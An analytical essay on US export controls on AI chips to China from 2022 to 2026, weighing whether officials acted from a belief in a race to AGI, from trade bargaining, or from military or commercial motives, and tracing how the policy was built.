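# US AI Chip Export Controls, 2022–2025, as Evidence on AGI-Race Motives

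## AI chips, export licences and the idea of a race to AGI

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the chips companies use to build and run large AI models. President Biden extended the restrictions to most of the world in his final days in office. President Trump dropped that extension, and later let some of the chips go to China on terms that gave the US government a share of the proceeds. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, has given mainly military reasons for the policy. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) it cited weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons systems and high-tech surveillance. Some supporters in the AI industry instead backed the policy because they expected AI to overtake human researchers within a few years, and thought that whichever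 country reached that point first would stay ahead for good.

### Who makes the chips

A large AI model is a list of numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that a computer combines with an input to produce an answer. Training finds good values for those numbers. The computer runs the model on a batch of data, measures the error, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce it, and repeats this many thousands of times. Inference is running the finished model for users. Both consist mostly of multiplications and additions that can be done in parallel, so they are far better suited to a graphics processor (GPU), a chip with thousands of small calculating units, than to the general-purpose processor in a laptop.

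Companies buy these chips by the thousand because training a model can take so much arithmetic. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the January 2025 rule restricted exports of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, performs at most about 990 trillion operations a second, so a single one would need some 3,200 years to reach that total. Twenty thousand of them would need about two months at full speed, and longer in practice because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

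The parts around the chip therefore matter too. High-bandwidth memory, stacked beside the processor, often limits how quickly a trained model can answer. Cables and switches join the chips into a cluster. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks chip numbers, estimates that networking makes up 15–20% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, with computing products making up the rest. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports Epoch AI data putting the total capacity of the world's AI chips at more than 15 million H100s' worth. The chips needed over 10 gigawatts of power, roughly twice New York City's consumption.

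Nvidia designs most AI chips. It began with graphics processors for video games, and in 2007 it released CUDA, software that let programmers use the same chips for other calculations. Researchers built their AI tools on CUDA for years, so a customer who switches to a rival's chip has to rewrite and retest code. Google is the big exception because it designs its own chips, called TPUs. They supply roughly four-fifths of its computing power, according to estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Nvidia chips supply most of the computing power at Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle.

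Nvidia owns no chip factories. It sends its designs to TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company), which makes chips only for other firms. A leading factory costs roughly $20 billion and is profitable only if it runs near full capacity. TSMC fills its plants by pooling orders from Apple, AMD, Nvidia and many others, and the volume gives its engineers practice at reducing the share of faulty chips. Samsung and Intel have the money to compete but have mostly trailed.

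TSMC in turn buys its machines from other companies. A factory builds a chip in dozens of layers. For each layer, one machine projects a pattern with light, and others lay down material, etch it away and inspect the result. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only seller of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan lead in the other steps. These firms have spent decades refining their machines alongside the few chipmakers that can afford them, and a newcomer has no chipmaker's production line to learn on. Chris McGuire, who was deputy senior director for technology and national security on Biden's National Security Council, discussed this supply chain in a 2026 podcast with Sebastian Mallaby, *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*. He said that the five firms produce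 the vast majority of the world's advanced chipmaking equipment and that American control over the chips depends on that equipment.

### How an export control works

The legal basis for the chip controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorises the President to regulate exports and directs Commerce to do most of the work, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's audit office. AI chips are "dual-use" goods, meaning they have both civilian and military applications. Congress set up its first comprehensive peacetime controls in 1949 to protect the domestic economy, further foreign policy and guard national security (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, 2021). Limits on computing speed are also much older than AI chips. In 2006 the government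 replaced one speed formula because the old one could no longer separate ordinary computers from the specialised machines that worried the Pentagon, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006).

Ordinary export controls start with the Commerce Control List, which describes goods by their technical specifications. If a chip fits a description and the rules cover its destination, the seller must get a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) before shipping. BIS judges applications under a review policy that it publishes in advance. Under a presumption of approval, it normally grants the licence unless it finds a problem, while under a presumption of denial it refuses unless the applicant shows a strong reason to grant it. Case-by-case review falls between the two. The government can therefore change its policy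 a great deal without changing the list. In January 2026, for example, BIS moved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, though the chip still needed a licence.

A list of goods does not stop a buyer who wants an ordinary product for a dangerous purpose, so BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that may not receive controlled goods without a licence. The Chinese telecommunications company Huawei is the best-known entry. The list applies only to the firms and subsidiaries it names, and the Congressional Research Service describes Chinese firms that restructured to get around it.

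The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to goods made abroad with American technology. It can cover a chip that a Chinese company designs and orders from TSMC, even if no American firm takes part and the chip never enters the United States, because TSMC's production line includes machines that use American technology. According to a summary that Berkeley Lab, a US government research laboratory, wrote for its staff, the October 2022 version applies if the chip meets the performance thresholds and the seller knows that it is bound for China. "Knowing" includes being aware of a high probability. McGuire argues that nobody can remove American technology from advanced chipmaking, so manufacturers have no practical way to avoid the rule. The controls are weaker against resale. A buyer in a third country may appear lawful but pass the chip on to a forbidden one, which officials call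 diversion, or smuggling if it is deliberate. This is also illegal, but enforcement depends on someone detecting it.

To say which chips count as advanced, the rules since October 2023 have used total processing performance, or TPP. It is roughly a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. For the H100:

990 × 16 = 15,840

TPP includes bit length because chips handle shorter numbers faster. The H100 does about twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so its TPP is about the same for both. TPP can also be added up across chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that a rule of November 2026 lets a data centre provide Chinese companies with up to 12,000,000 TPP of computing power without a licence, equivalent to about 760 H100s. TPP does not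 measure memory, so a chip can have a low TPP and still be very good at inference. Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market, was one such chip.

Under *Part 750*, the Bureau of Industry and Security's regulation on licence applications, the Departments of Defense, Energy and State may review any application the bureau receives. Each has 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and a department that does not respond is treated as having no objection. If the agencies disagree, the case goes to a committee whose chair decides. A department that objects to the decision can appeal to a second committee, then to a board that includes the Secretary of Commerce, and finally to the President. The process is limited to 90 days, not counting certain pauses. Agencies also vote on additions to the Entity List, under rules that CustomsMobile reproduces.

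These procedures govern individual applications and listings. The large decisions have often come from the White House, and sometimes from departments that take no part in licensing. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which announced BIS's November 2026 rule, states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. The reasons BIS gives in a rule are therefore good evidence of the official case, but weaker evidence of what the people who ordered the rule were thinking.

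### AGI, a decisive lead and a closing window

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. There is no agreed test for it, and officials use such terms loosely, so an official who uses one is not necessarily making a forecast. In its November 2026 announcement, for example, BIS used the phrase "advanced super intelligence (SI) chips and servers" for AI chips that companies were already buying.

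A decisive lead is an advantage so large that the country behind can no longer catch up, or cannot resist what the leader does with it. The usual argument for expecting one is that once AI systems can do AI research, each generation helps to build the next one faster, so a lead of a few months could grow into a gap that no rival can close. This process would need computing power both to run the AI systems doing the research and to train their successors.

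Someone who believes this, and also believes that the threshold is only years away, will think that a lead in computing power matters most now and cannot be won later. On this view the controls need not last. Mallaby recalls the unnamed head of a major AI lab telling him two or three years earlier that it would not matter if the controls leaked, because they only had to slow China for three or four years, and then "this will be over". The remark expresses this view very clearly, but it is second-hand and comes from a businessman, so it cannot show what the government believed.

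Mallaby now thinks the idea is too simple. An AI that improves its own code still has to be adopted by law firms and armies, where contracts, security checks and habits slow it down, and a country six months behind on models might be quicker to put them to use. McGuire adds that a follower can narrow the gap by training its models on the outputs of the leader's, a technique called distillation. He still expects self-improvement to widen the American lead, but not to make it suddenly insurmountable.

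McGuire also denies that Biden's officials were counting on such a moment. He told Mallaby that they wanted "as large of a lead as possible" over China, whether or not AGI arrived. McGuire helped to make the policy and was defending it some years later, so his account needs checking against documents from the time. It separates two beliefs that people often conflate. He says officials took seriously the prospect of models that think as well as humans and wanted to be ahead when they came, but did not believe that their arrival would end the contest. A government with that outlook would want to keep its controls permanently.

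The controls target chips because they are easier to restrict than the data, talent and methods that AI also depends on. Chips are physical objects that officials can count and stop at a border, and their manufacture depends on the handful of companies described above. Data can be copied, and methods spread through published papers and people who change jobs. The controls also rested on a forecast. McGuire says that from 2021 the administration worked on the theory that models would keep improving as developers put more computing power into them. Some officials were certain of this. McGuire thought it a strong possibility and judged the controls worth having either way.

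Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power, while the five largest American data-centre owners held more than 70%. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and computing that Chinese firms rent abroad.

Controlling AI chips serves many purposes, so it is hard to infer the US government's motives from its decision to restrict them. The same H100 could help train a precursor to AGI or design a missile. Selling it also earns money for Nvidia, and access to it is something American negotiators can offer Beijing.

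### The decisions in order

- **October 2022:** BIS restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them.
- **October 2023:** BIS changes the limits to catch chips that Nvidia had redesigned for China.
- **December 2024:** BIS restricts high-bandwidth memory and adds 140 organisations to the Entity List.
- **January 2025:** The diffusion framework sets licensing rules for chip sales to most of the world.
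- **April 2025:** The Trump administration requires a licence for Nvidia's H20, which stops its sale to China.
- **May 2025:** BIS announces that it will not enforce the diffusion framework.
- **July–August 2025:** The administration lets H20 sales resume, with 15% of the proceeds to go to the government.
- **September 2025:** BIS extends the Entity List to affiliates of listed firms.
- **November 2025:** BIS suspends that extension for a year in response to trade talks with China, as Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) explains.
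- **December 2025–January 2026:** Trump agrees to H200 sales to China, and the administration pairs a new licence rule with a 25% import tariff, an arrangement that the Congressional Research Service (2026) analyses.
- **November 2026:** BIS restricts Chinese firms' remote use of chips abroad, requires licences for five more countries and formally removes most of the diffusion framework.

Officials may have made these decisions because they believed in a race to AGI with little time left, because they were bargaining over trade, or for other reasons, such as holding back China's armed forces or protecting American companies' sales. Their motives may have differed from one date to the next.

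## What a race motive and a bargaining motive would each predict

Officials seldom state every reason for a decision publicly, so outsiders have to infer some of their motives from what they did. An official who thinks AGI is three years away should act differently from one who wants something to trade for lower tariffs. The difference should show in which chips the government bans, how fast it closes loopholes, whether it offers to relax the controls in negotiations, how much it spends on enforcement, and how much harm to American companies and allies it accepts.

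Most explanations for the controls fall under four motives. A race motive means restricting chips so that the United States reaches AGI, or a decisive lead in AI, before China does. It usually goes with a belief that the time to get there first is running out. A bargaining motive means treating the restrictions as something to trade for tariff cuts, minerals, revenue or other concessions. A military motive means wanting to hold back Chinese weapons, codebreaking and surveillance, whatever happens with AGI. A commercial motive means wanting to protect American firms' sales and market share, or their influence over which technology other countries use.

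| | Race | Bargaining | Military | Commercial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips banned | All that help to train or run leading models, whoever buys them | Those Beijing most wants | Those useful for weapons, codebreaking and surveillance | As few as possible |
| Closing gaps | Within months | Quickly before talks, hardly at all during them | Steadily, for as long as the rivalry lasts | Slowly, after consulting industry |
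| Use in negotiations | None | Central | Only for security concessions | Possible, if it opens a market |
| Enforcement | Large and immediate, aimed at bulk smuggling | Enough to make the ban hurt | Large and lasting, aimed at military buyers | Small |
| Accepted cost | Very high for a few years | High only until a deal | In proportion to the military gain | Low |

A government that wants to bargain may well begin with a strict ban, because Beijing will concede nothing to remove a restriction that does not hurt. An observer can therefore learn little about the motive from the ban's strictness until Beijing makes an offer. A government that believed the next three years would decide the race would not trade its lead for minerals or tariff cuts. It would also want to close loopholes quickly, since one left open for a year would last a third of that time.

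The race and military motives are harder to tell apart, because both give a reason to ban the best chips. They differ most over how many chips matter. Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, set out the race case in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to need millions of chips. He did not think the controls had to stop a few tens of thousands from getting through. He argued that smugglers can hide a billion dollars' worth of trade but would struggle to hide ten or a hundred billion.

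Weapons designers need far fewer chips than that. Tarun Chhabra, who coordinated technology policy on Biden's National Security Council before he joined Anthropic, said in a September 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, that nuclear modelling and weapons design use such chips, but not on a scale that export controls would really affect. An official worried about those uses would focus on stopping small shipments to weapons institutes, while one racing to AGI would worry more about ordinary companies buying hundreds of thousands of chips.

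Even this difference is smaller than it looks, because an official with purely military aims also has a reason to restrict civilian buyers. Chhabra also said that Chinese technology companies no longer resist demands from the security services, and that firms already selling those services cloud computing will obviously sell them AI too. The losses officials will accept are perhaps a better clue to their motive. The Foreign Service Journal (2025) quotes a 1958 definition by the economist Thomas Schelling, under which export controls should weaken a rival's military by enough to justify the losses to the country that imposes them, including military ones. Officials who apply that standard will at some point stop tightening controls, while those who expect a permanent lead can justify almost any temporary loss.

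### Why it matters when AGI arrives

Denying China chips slows its AI companies at once, because they cannot train or run as many models. It also sends them to Huawei and other domestic suppliers, which gain the money and customers they need to improve. Selling chips gives China more computing power now and less reason to build its own chip industry.

*US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a brief the International Center for Law & Economics wrote for the new Trump administration, treats when transformative AI arrives as the most important factor in the choice of policy. If it arrives within two or three years, China will not have time to replace American chips. If it takes ten years or more, the controls may mainly cost Nvidia revenue and speed China's move to self-sufficiency. The brief quotes the chip analyst Dylan Patel, who thought the restrictions would make China the long-run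 winner unless AI did something in the short term.

A toy example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Suppose the only thing that matters is how much AI computing power China has, as a percentage of America's, in the year that decisive AI arrives. If Washington sells, Chinese companies buy enough American chips to hold 50%, neglect the domestic ones, and stay at 50%. If Washington denies, China has only the 10% that its own factories supply, but those factories now have every Chinese customer and add 4 percentage points a year:

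China's percentage after *t* years of denial = 10 + 4*t*

| Decisive AI arrives in | China's percentage under denial | China's percentage under sales | Better for the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 22 | 50 | Denial |
| 10 years | 50 | 50 | No difference |
| 15 years | 70 | 50 | Sales |

Nobody knows when AI will arrive, so an official has to weigh both cases. Denial gains the United States 28 points if AI arrives in 3 years and loses it 20 points if AI arrives in 15. If those are the only two possibilities and *p* is the probability of the early date, denial is the better bet when 28*p* > 20(1 − *p*), or *p* is above about 42%. An official can therefore act on a race motive while thinking that AGI will probably not come soon. Chhabra told ChinaTalk that a 60% or 70% chance of transformative AI within three years would already have large consequences for American strategy.

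The result depends heavily on the assumption that denial makes Chinese industry grow. Chhabra rejects it. He thinks there is almost no chance of stopping China from building its own chips, and dates its decision to do so to the first Trump administration's actions against the Chinese telecoms companies ZTE and Huawei. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, similarly writes in *The Tech High Ground* (2026) that Chinese leaders had made domestic chips a top priority, and put large amounts of public money into them, before anyone contemplated the controls. If they are right, China reaches 70% in year 15 whatever Washington does, American sales can only add to that, and denial never does worse than selling. Two officials with the same forecast for AGI could therefore disagree about selling chips only because they disagree about whether denial makes Chinese industry grow.

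The example also assumes that the controls have the most effect at the beginning. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS that explicitly describes the controls as part of a push to reach AGI first, argues that they have more effect later. Training GPT-4 took about 25,000 chips, and by 2030 a leading model may need millions. China could already gather 100,000 chips in one place by combining smuggled, permitted and domestic ones, enough to match the largest American training runs of the time, but according to the paper it probably could not keep this up as the numbers grow. Someone who accepts that argument would want to keep the controls even if AGI were fifteen years away.

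History gives some reason to doubt it. From 1949 the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee known as CoCom. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) finds that the list of banned goods kept growing, that allies increasingly resented the costs, and that the Soviet Union obtained key technologies anyway through smuggling, espionage and resale. According to the paper, the Soviet Union fell behind mostly because its economy could not put the technology to use, a weakness China does not share. The paper also cites a 1978 estimate by the Pentagon official in charge of the controls that those on electronics contributed to an American lead of two to five years. A government might need a lead of that size only once if AGI is three years away, but would have to keep renewing it in a military rivalry lasting four decades.

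Computing power may be a poor measure of a country's strength in AI. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that developers increasingly improve their models through better algorithms, and cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released a strong model far more cheaply than its American competitors. Amodei drew the opposite lesson from DeepSeek, arguing that when training becomes more efficient, companies spend the savings on a better model, so the country with more chips still comes out ahead.

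According to ICLE, the technology analyst Ben Thompson would take a middle course between selling and denying, dropping the controls on finished chips and tightening those on the machines that make them. In the toy example, China would then stay at 50% for longer, because it could buy chips and would struggle to make its own. So a government that sells chips may still be trying to preserve a lead, but over a longer period. One way to check is to look at its policy on chipmaking equipment.

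### How much one decision can show

A decision is evidence for one motive over another only if one of them made it more likely. Suppose an observer starts out undecided, giving the race motive and the military motive 50% each, and the government then bans the fastest training chips. Say, again with invented numbers, that a government racing to AGI would do this with a probability of 95%, and one worried about weapons with a probability of 90%. The rule for updating is:

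new odds = old odds × (probability under the race motive ÷ probability under the military motive)

The ban moves the odds of a race motive from 1 to 1 × 0.95 ÷ 0.90 = 1.06, which raises its probability from 50% to 51%. The ban was likely under either motive, so although it was dramatic, it is almost no evidence of which one was at work. Ten such bans would raise the probability of a race motive only to 63%, and that assumes the ten decisions were independent. In practice, the same officials tend to model each rule on the last.

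Suppose officials learn that Chinese AI companies are buying a slightly slower chip in bulk, and leave it on sale for a year. A government in a hurry to reach AGI might have a 20% chance of doing this. One concerned mainly with weapons laboratories might have a 50% chance, since few of the chips go there. Starting again from even odds, the odds of a race motive become 1 × 0.20 ÷ 0.50 = 0.4. This one surprising decision therefore lowers the probability of a race motive from 50% to 29%, a much larger change than ten expected decisions produced.

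Trading chips for minerals would distinguish a race motive from a bargaining motive even more clearly. If such a trade has a 5% probability under a race motive and 60% under a bargaining motive, seeing one cuts the odds of race against bargaining by a factor of twelve. All these probabilities are judgements, and people can reasonably choose others. But they need to choose them before looking at what the government did, because afterwards it is easy to explain any decision as part of the race.

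### Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds, and the Brookings reply

In January 2026, Sullivan and Tal Feldman, a law student who had built AI systems for the government, published "Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence" in *Foreign Affairs*, offering a framework for choosing AI policy when nobody knows how the technology will develop. They ask whether AI will accelerate towards superintelligence or plateau for an extended period, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is really racing to the frontier. They define superintelligence as AI that far outpaces humans and can improve itself, a higher bar than AGI. Two answers to each question give eight possible worlds.

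If superintelligence is achievable, copying is hard and China is racing, they would tighten export controls "to the limits of enforceability". If AI plateaus but copying is still hard and China is still racing, they would keep the controls, which "remain valuable" for slowing China down. Their case for controls is weaker where copying is easy. Even with superintelligence in reach, chip controls would then be essentially useless if China had built a workable alternative to American hardware, and would otherwise mostly buy time. If copying is easy and AI plateaus, the controls might hinder the spread of American technology abroad. The ease of copying thus changes their advice at least as much as the prospect of superintelligence does.

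They recommend that the government plan for the world it thinks most likely, hedge against the most dangerous ones, and identify which policies it could reverse. Both selling chips and banning their sale can have permanent effects. Washington cannot recall chips that have been sold, and if a ban creates a strong Chinese chip industry, lifting the ban will not undo that.

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) replied in February, after Trump had agreed to let Nvidia's H200 into China. It considers only whether AI progress will accelerate or plateau. It grants that a blockade might have made sense if superintelligence had been a few years away and had depended on chips that only the United States could supply. But it argues that AI scaling, meaning improvement through larger models, more data and more computing power, "seems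 to have hit a wall". Future gains would come from useful applications, and the leading models had become commodities that differed mainly in price and convenience. Chinese companies were already producing good models under the controls. Strict controls would therefore shut American firms out of the world's largest chip market and leave it to Chinese suppliers.

The premise of a plateau was wrong. Epoch AI keeps an index that combines many benchmarks into a single score. When the Brookings article appeared, the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, scored 156.2. By June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 162.5, a gain of 6 points in under four months. Non-reasoning models, which do not work through a problem step by step before answering, had been gaining about that much in a year. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI's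 *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three of the four measures it examined. On the fourth, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, they improved steadily.

AI has also begun to speed up AI research, which Sullivan and Feldman's superintelligence would depend on. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), researchers with access to internal data estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives METR's range as 1.1 to 2.9 times, or 1.4 times when the comparison includes other companies' models. METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training computing power was not the cause.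 Brookings therefore had a point that progress no longer comes simply from using more chips for training, but it was mistaken in concluding that progress had slowed as a result.

Its claim that models are becoming commodities has held up better. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that leading models were converging even as they gained 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be hard for AI. In March 2026, DeepSeek trailed Anthropic by 79 points in a ranking where people vote between two models' answers, which means that voters would prefer Anthropic's answer only about 61% of the time.

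Chinese developers have also been catching up. Brookings said that Zhipu's GLM-5, released in February 2026, was similar to American models at coding. On Epoch AI's broader index, GLM-5 scored 146.2, a level OpenAI had passed ten months earlier. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157.3, slightly above the best American model of five months before. The margins of error are wide, but the gap appears to have shrunk by about half.

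Late 2026 thus looks more like a world where AI keeps accelerating and rivals follow quickly than like the plateau Brookings described. In such a world, Sullivan and Feldman find chip controls less compelling but still useful for buying time, so part of the case for loosening them remains. Fast progress also doesn't prove that superintelligence is close. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal puts it three to five years away if scaling continues to work, and adds that this is "not a given".

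Motives should be judged by what officials believed when they decided. An official who agreed to sell chips in December 2025 because he expected AI progress to plateau was wrong, but his decision still followed from his forecast. Brookings also claims that expectations of imminent superintelligence led to the 2023 update of the controls and to the diffusion framework, but it quotes no official to support this.

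### Where the test can mislead

A rule is often a compromise among officials. Chhabra told ChinaTalk that he would have liked to do more, faster, and that officials responsible for trade or for relations with Beijing push against this unless someone in the discussion speaks for technology. A loophole may therefore stay open for a year because nobody important believed in a race, or because those who did lost the argument. Congress also sets the enforcement budget, so a small budget may be weak evidence about the White House's motives. For these reasons, the invented probability of a slow response under a race motive was 20% rather than close to zero.

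People can also hold several motives at once. Sullivan wants tight controls on advanced chips and calls computing power one of America's most decisive advantages, which sounds like a race motive. But he calls the idea of a race to a finish line misleading and writes that the contest "has no end date". He also cares about military strength and American industry, so his support for a ban would not show which concern mattered most to him.

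Expecting AGI soon also doesn't commit anyone to denying China chips. *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if AGI is near, it is too late for chip production policy to matter. After readers objected, its author added that controls on chip exports probably would matter. Others who expect AGI soon might oppose controls because they fear a war over Taiwan. ICLE points out that China has less to lose from a war that destroys TSMC's factories if it cannot buy their chips anyway.

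An official who feared losing control of superintelligence might offer Beijing chips in return for an agreement to slow down. Sullivan and Feldman consider such a mutual restraint agreement in the same scenario where they would tighten controls most, though they doubt it would last. From the outside, that offer would look much like trade bargaining. Washington's demands would help distinguish the two, because soybean purchases, unlike limits on AI development, would not address that official's fear.

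## How denying China computing power became US policy, 2019 to September 2022

The first Trump administration created most of the tools that Biden's officials later used against Chinese AI, but for other reasons. In May 2019 it put the telecoms company Huawei on the Entity List. The Justice Department had charged Huawei that January with evading American sanctions on Iran, and security officials feared that Beijing could use the company's equipment to spy on foreign phone networks.

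The listing hurt Huawei much less than the administration had promised. Gregory Allen, an adviser at CSIS, told The Wire China that suppliers avoided the restrictions by arguing that goods made abroad were not American exports. In 2020 the administration closed this gap by applying the foreign direct product rule to Huawei, which forced TSMC to stop making Huawei's chips. In December 2020 Commerce also put SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, on the Entity List, citing its links to the Chinese military.

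American officials meanwhile pressed the Dutch government to stop ASML from selling China its extreme-ultraviolet machines. In an early 2026 interview with The Wire China, *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China*, Sullivan called this step "quite important" and said Biden's officials had built on it.

Officials could have adopted all of these measures without expecting AGI. Concerns about spying, sanctions and the Chinese military's supply of chips would have been reason enough, even if AI had never improved again. The measures also did not affect most of China's supply of AI chips. Huawei lost the AI processors that TSMC had been making for it, but Alibaba and Baidu could buy as many of Nvidia's best chips as they could afford until August 2022. An official who thought a race to AGI was under way would have restricted those sales first.

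### A plan to limit computing power

Around the same time, a few researchers outside government began to ask whether export controls could slow a whole country's progress in AI. *Export Controls in the Age of AI* (Leung, Fischer and Dafoe, 2019) took up the question that August, as Washington was realising that "business as usual" would no longer preserve its technological lead. Much of the detailed work then came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank that Georgetown University opened earlier that year. Its director was Jason Matheny, who had run the US intelligence agencies' research fund.

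In *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* (2019), CSET's Saif Khan identified photolithography, the step that prints a chip's pattern with light, as China's weakest point. Only Dutch and Japanese companies sold the machines that China needed to make chips with features of 45 nanometres or smaller, a standard the industry had reached more than ten years earlier. Khan judged that China would very likely fail to build a competitive photolithography industry within a decade, because it lacked skilled workers, the machines were complex and the existing firms were far ahead.

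CSIS's *AI Export Controls for National Security*, posted while Mark Esper was defence secretary in 2019–20, also identified chipmaking equipment as the best opportunity to slow rivals' AI. It argued that AI might reshape the military balance and that more computing power was part of what drove AI progress. In *The AI triad and what it means for national security strategy* (2020), Ben Buchanan, also at CSET, gave policymakers a simple framework in which AI depends on computing power, algorithms and data. He thought governments paid a great deal of attention to algorithms and data but often overlooked computing power.

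These researchers wanted to protect a lead in AI, but gave broad reasons for doing so. Flynn (2020), in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, warned of "substantial national and global security risks" if democracies lost their lead, and mentioned uses of AI that affect human rights. Khan's forecast covered ten years, and his findings could have been used by someone who expected AGI in three years or by someone who expected only a long rivalry.

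The US could also control the machines without denying China the chips. Without the machines, Chinese companies have to import advanced chips, so American firms keep their customers and Washington can still cut off the supply later. Khan seems to have favoured this outcome. CSET's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, which he wrote in January 2021, recommends "maintaining China's advanced chip dependence". Ben Thompson would later propose a similar middle course. A government that bans the chips as well gives up the sales and the leverage, so it has to believe that what China would do with the chips in the next few years is worse than losing both. The decision to add chips to the plan is therefore better evidence of what officials thought about AI than the decision to control machines.

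The idea gained official backing from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to study how AI could strengthen national security. Its 2021 report recommended that the United States impose export controls on China and stay at least two generations ahead in chips. Chris McGuire, who led the commission's research, told The Wire China that his colleagues had seen a chokepoint in the supply chain, and that Trump's measures had shown the government had the legal tools to use it.

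### The researchers join the government

By 2021 the people who had written these proposals were in a position to carry them out. Matheny took a senior post in both the National Security Council (NSC) and the White House science office. Tarun Chhabra, who had written CSET reports on controlling the flow of chips and equipment, became the NSC's senior director for technology. McGuire joined his team, and Buchanan and Khan also entered the administration. According to The Wire China, they had instructions to start on controls for chipmaking equipment during Biden's presidential transition. The plan later grew to include AI chips.

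The fullest account of what happened next comes from the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank that interviewed 33 former Biden officials. By the summer of 2021 the NSC's technology staff had set out their approach in an internal strategy paper, which the cabinet-level Principals Committee approved. The staff had an initial plan for the controls by the end of the year, and Biden approved the controls by early 2022. He told his staff to use "a scalpel" on the chip controls, but to "go for the jugular" in technological competition with China generally.

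The plan influenced US policy on Russia before it took effect against China. At a Christmas party in 2021, with Russian troops massing on Ukraine's border, Sullivan asked why the United States would not do to Russia what it was planning to do to China. The United States applied the foreign direct product rule to Russia right after the invasion in February 2022.

The China controls took until October. Carnegie describes a long argument in which the NSC, the Pentagon and the Departments of State and Energy wanted strict controls, while Commerce, the US Trade Representative and above all the Treasury were more doubtful. Treasury officials expected China to catch up anyway. They thought cutting off chips would push Beijing to build its own industry, while continued sales would keep American technology inside Chinese systems and give Washington leverage in later negotiations over AI. The Treasury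 was now using part of Khan's argument for dependence against his former colleagues. The NSC answered that Xi Jinping was already replacing foreign chips and software as fast as he could, so selling would only help the Chinese military and state hackers in the meantime.

Biden sided with the NSC. Carnegie reports that he thought it was common sense not to give China technology that could endanger American lives, which is a very general military reason.

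There is little sign of a bargaining motive for the controls in 2022. Those who wanted to keep something to negotiate with opposed strict controls. Supporters of strict controls did think about how Beijing would respond, but as a risk to limit. In ChinaTalk's *Jake Sullivan*, a 2025 interview, Sullivan said that he and his colleagues had considered the risk of retaliation beforehand and kept the controls narrow partly to avoid it.

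About ten months passed between the first plan and the rule, and Nvidia kept selling its A100 chips to China for most of that time. Carnegie's interviews suggest that the officials who wanted to move fast spent those months overcoming opposition from other officials and a fierce lobbying campaign by chipmakers. They were also trying to persuade Japan and the Netherlands to join in. The delay is therefore weaker evidence against a race motive than it would be on its own.

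Two events led US officials to stop waiting. Nvidia was about to start full production of the H100, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could get it. Then, in August 2022, US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and China fired missiles into the waters around the island. A former official told The Wire China that the controls were not a direct response, but that China's reaction had created an "enabling environment". On 26 August the US government privately told Nvidia that it would need licences to sell the A100 and H100 to China.

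### What officials say they believed

Carnegie's account also contains the most direct evidence of a race motive. It reports that Biden officials saw the restrictions as an essential tool for winning the race to AGI and the economic, political and military power that would come with it. Carnegie attributes this view to the officials as a group, so it is unclear how many of them held it and whether they already did in 2022. Officials also spoke of a "decisive decade" in which AI, quantum computing and biotechnology would bring outsized gains to whichever country acquired them first. This describes a kind of race too, but one over three technologies and ten years rather than over AGI specifically.

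The technology staff's sense of urgency came from an assumption that Carnegie loosely describes as an "exponential correlation" between computing power and AI capabilities. OpenAI researchers had reported in January 2020 that a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a language model cut its prediction error by only about a tenth. The exponential growth was in computing power, but the improvement was so regular that developers had good reason to keep buying more chips.

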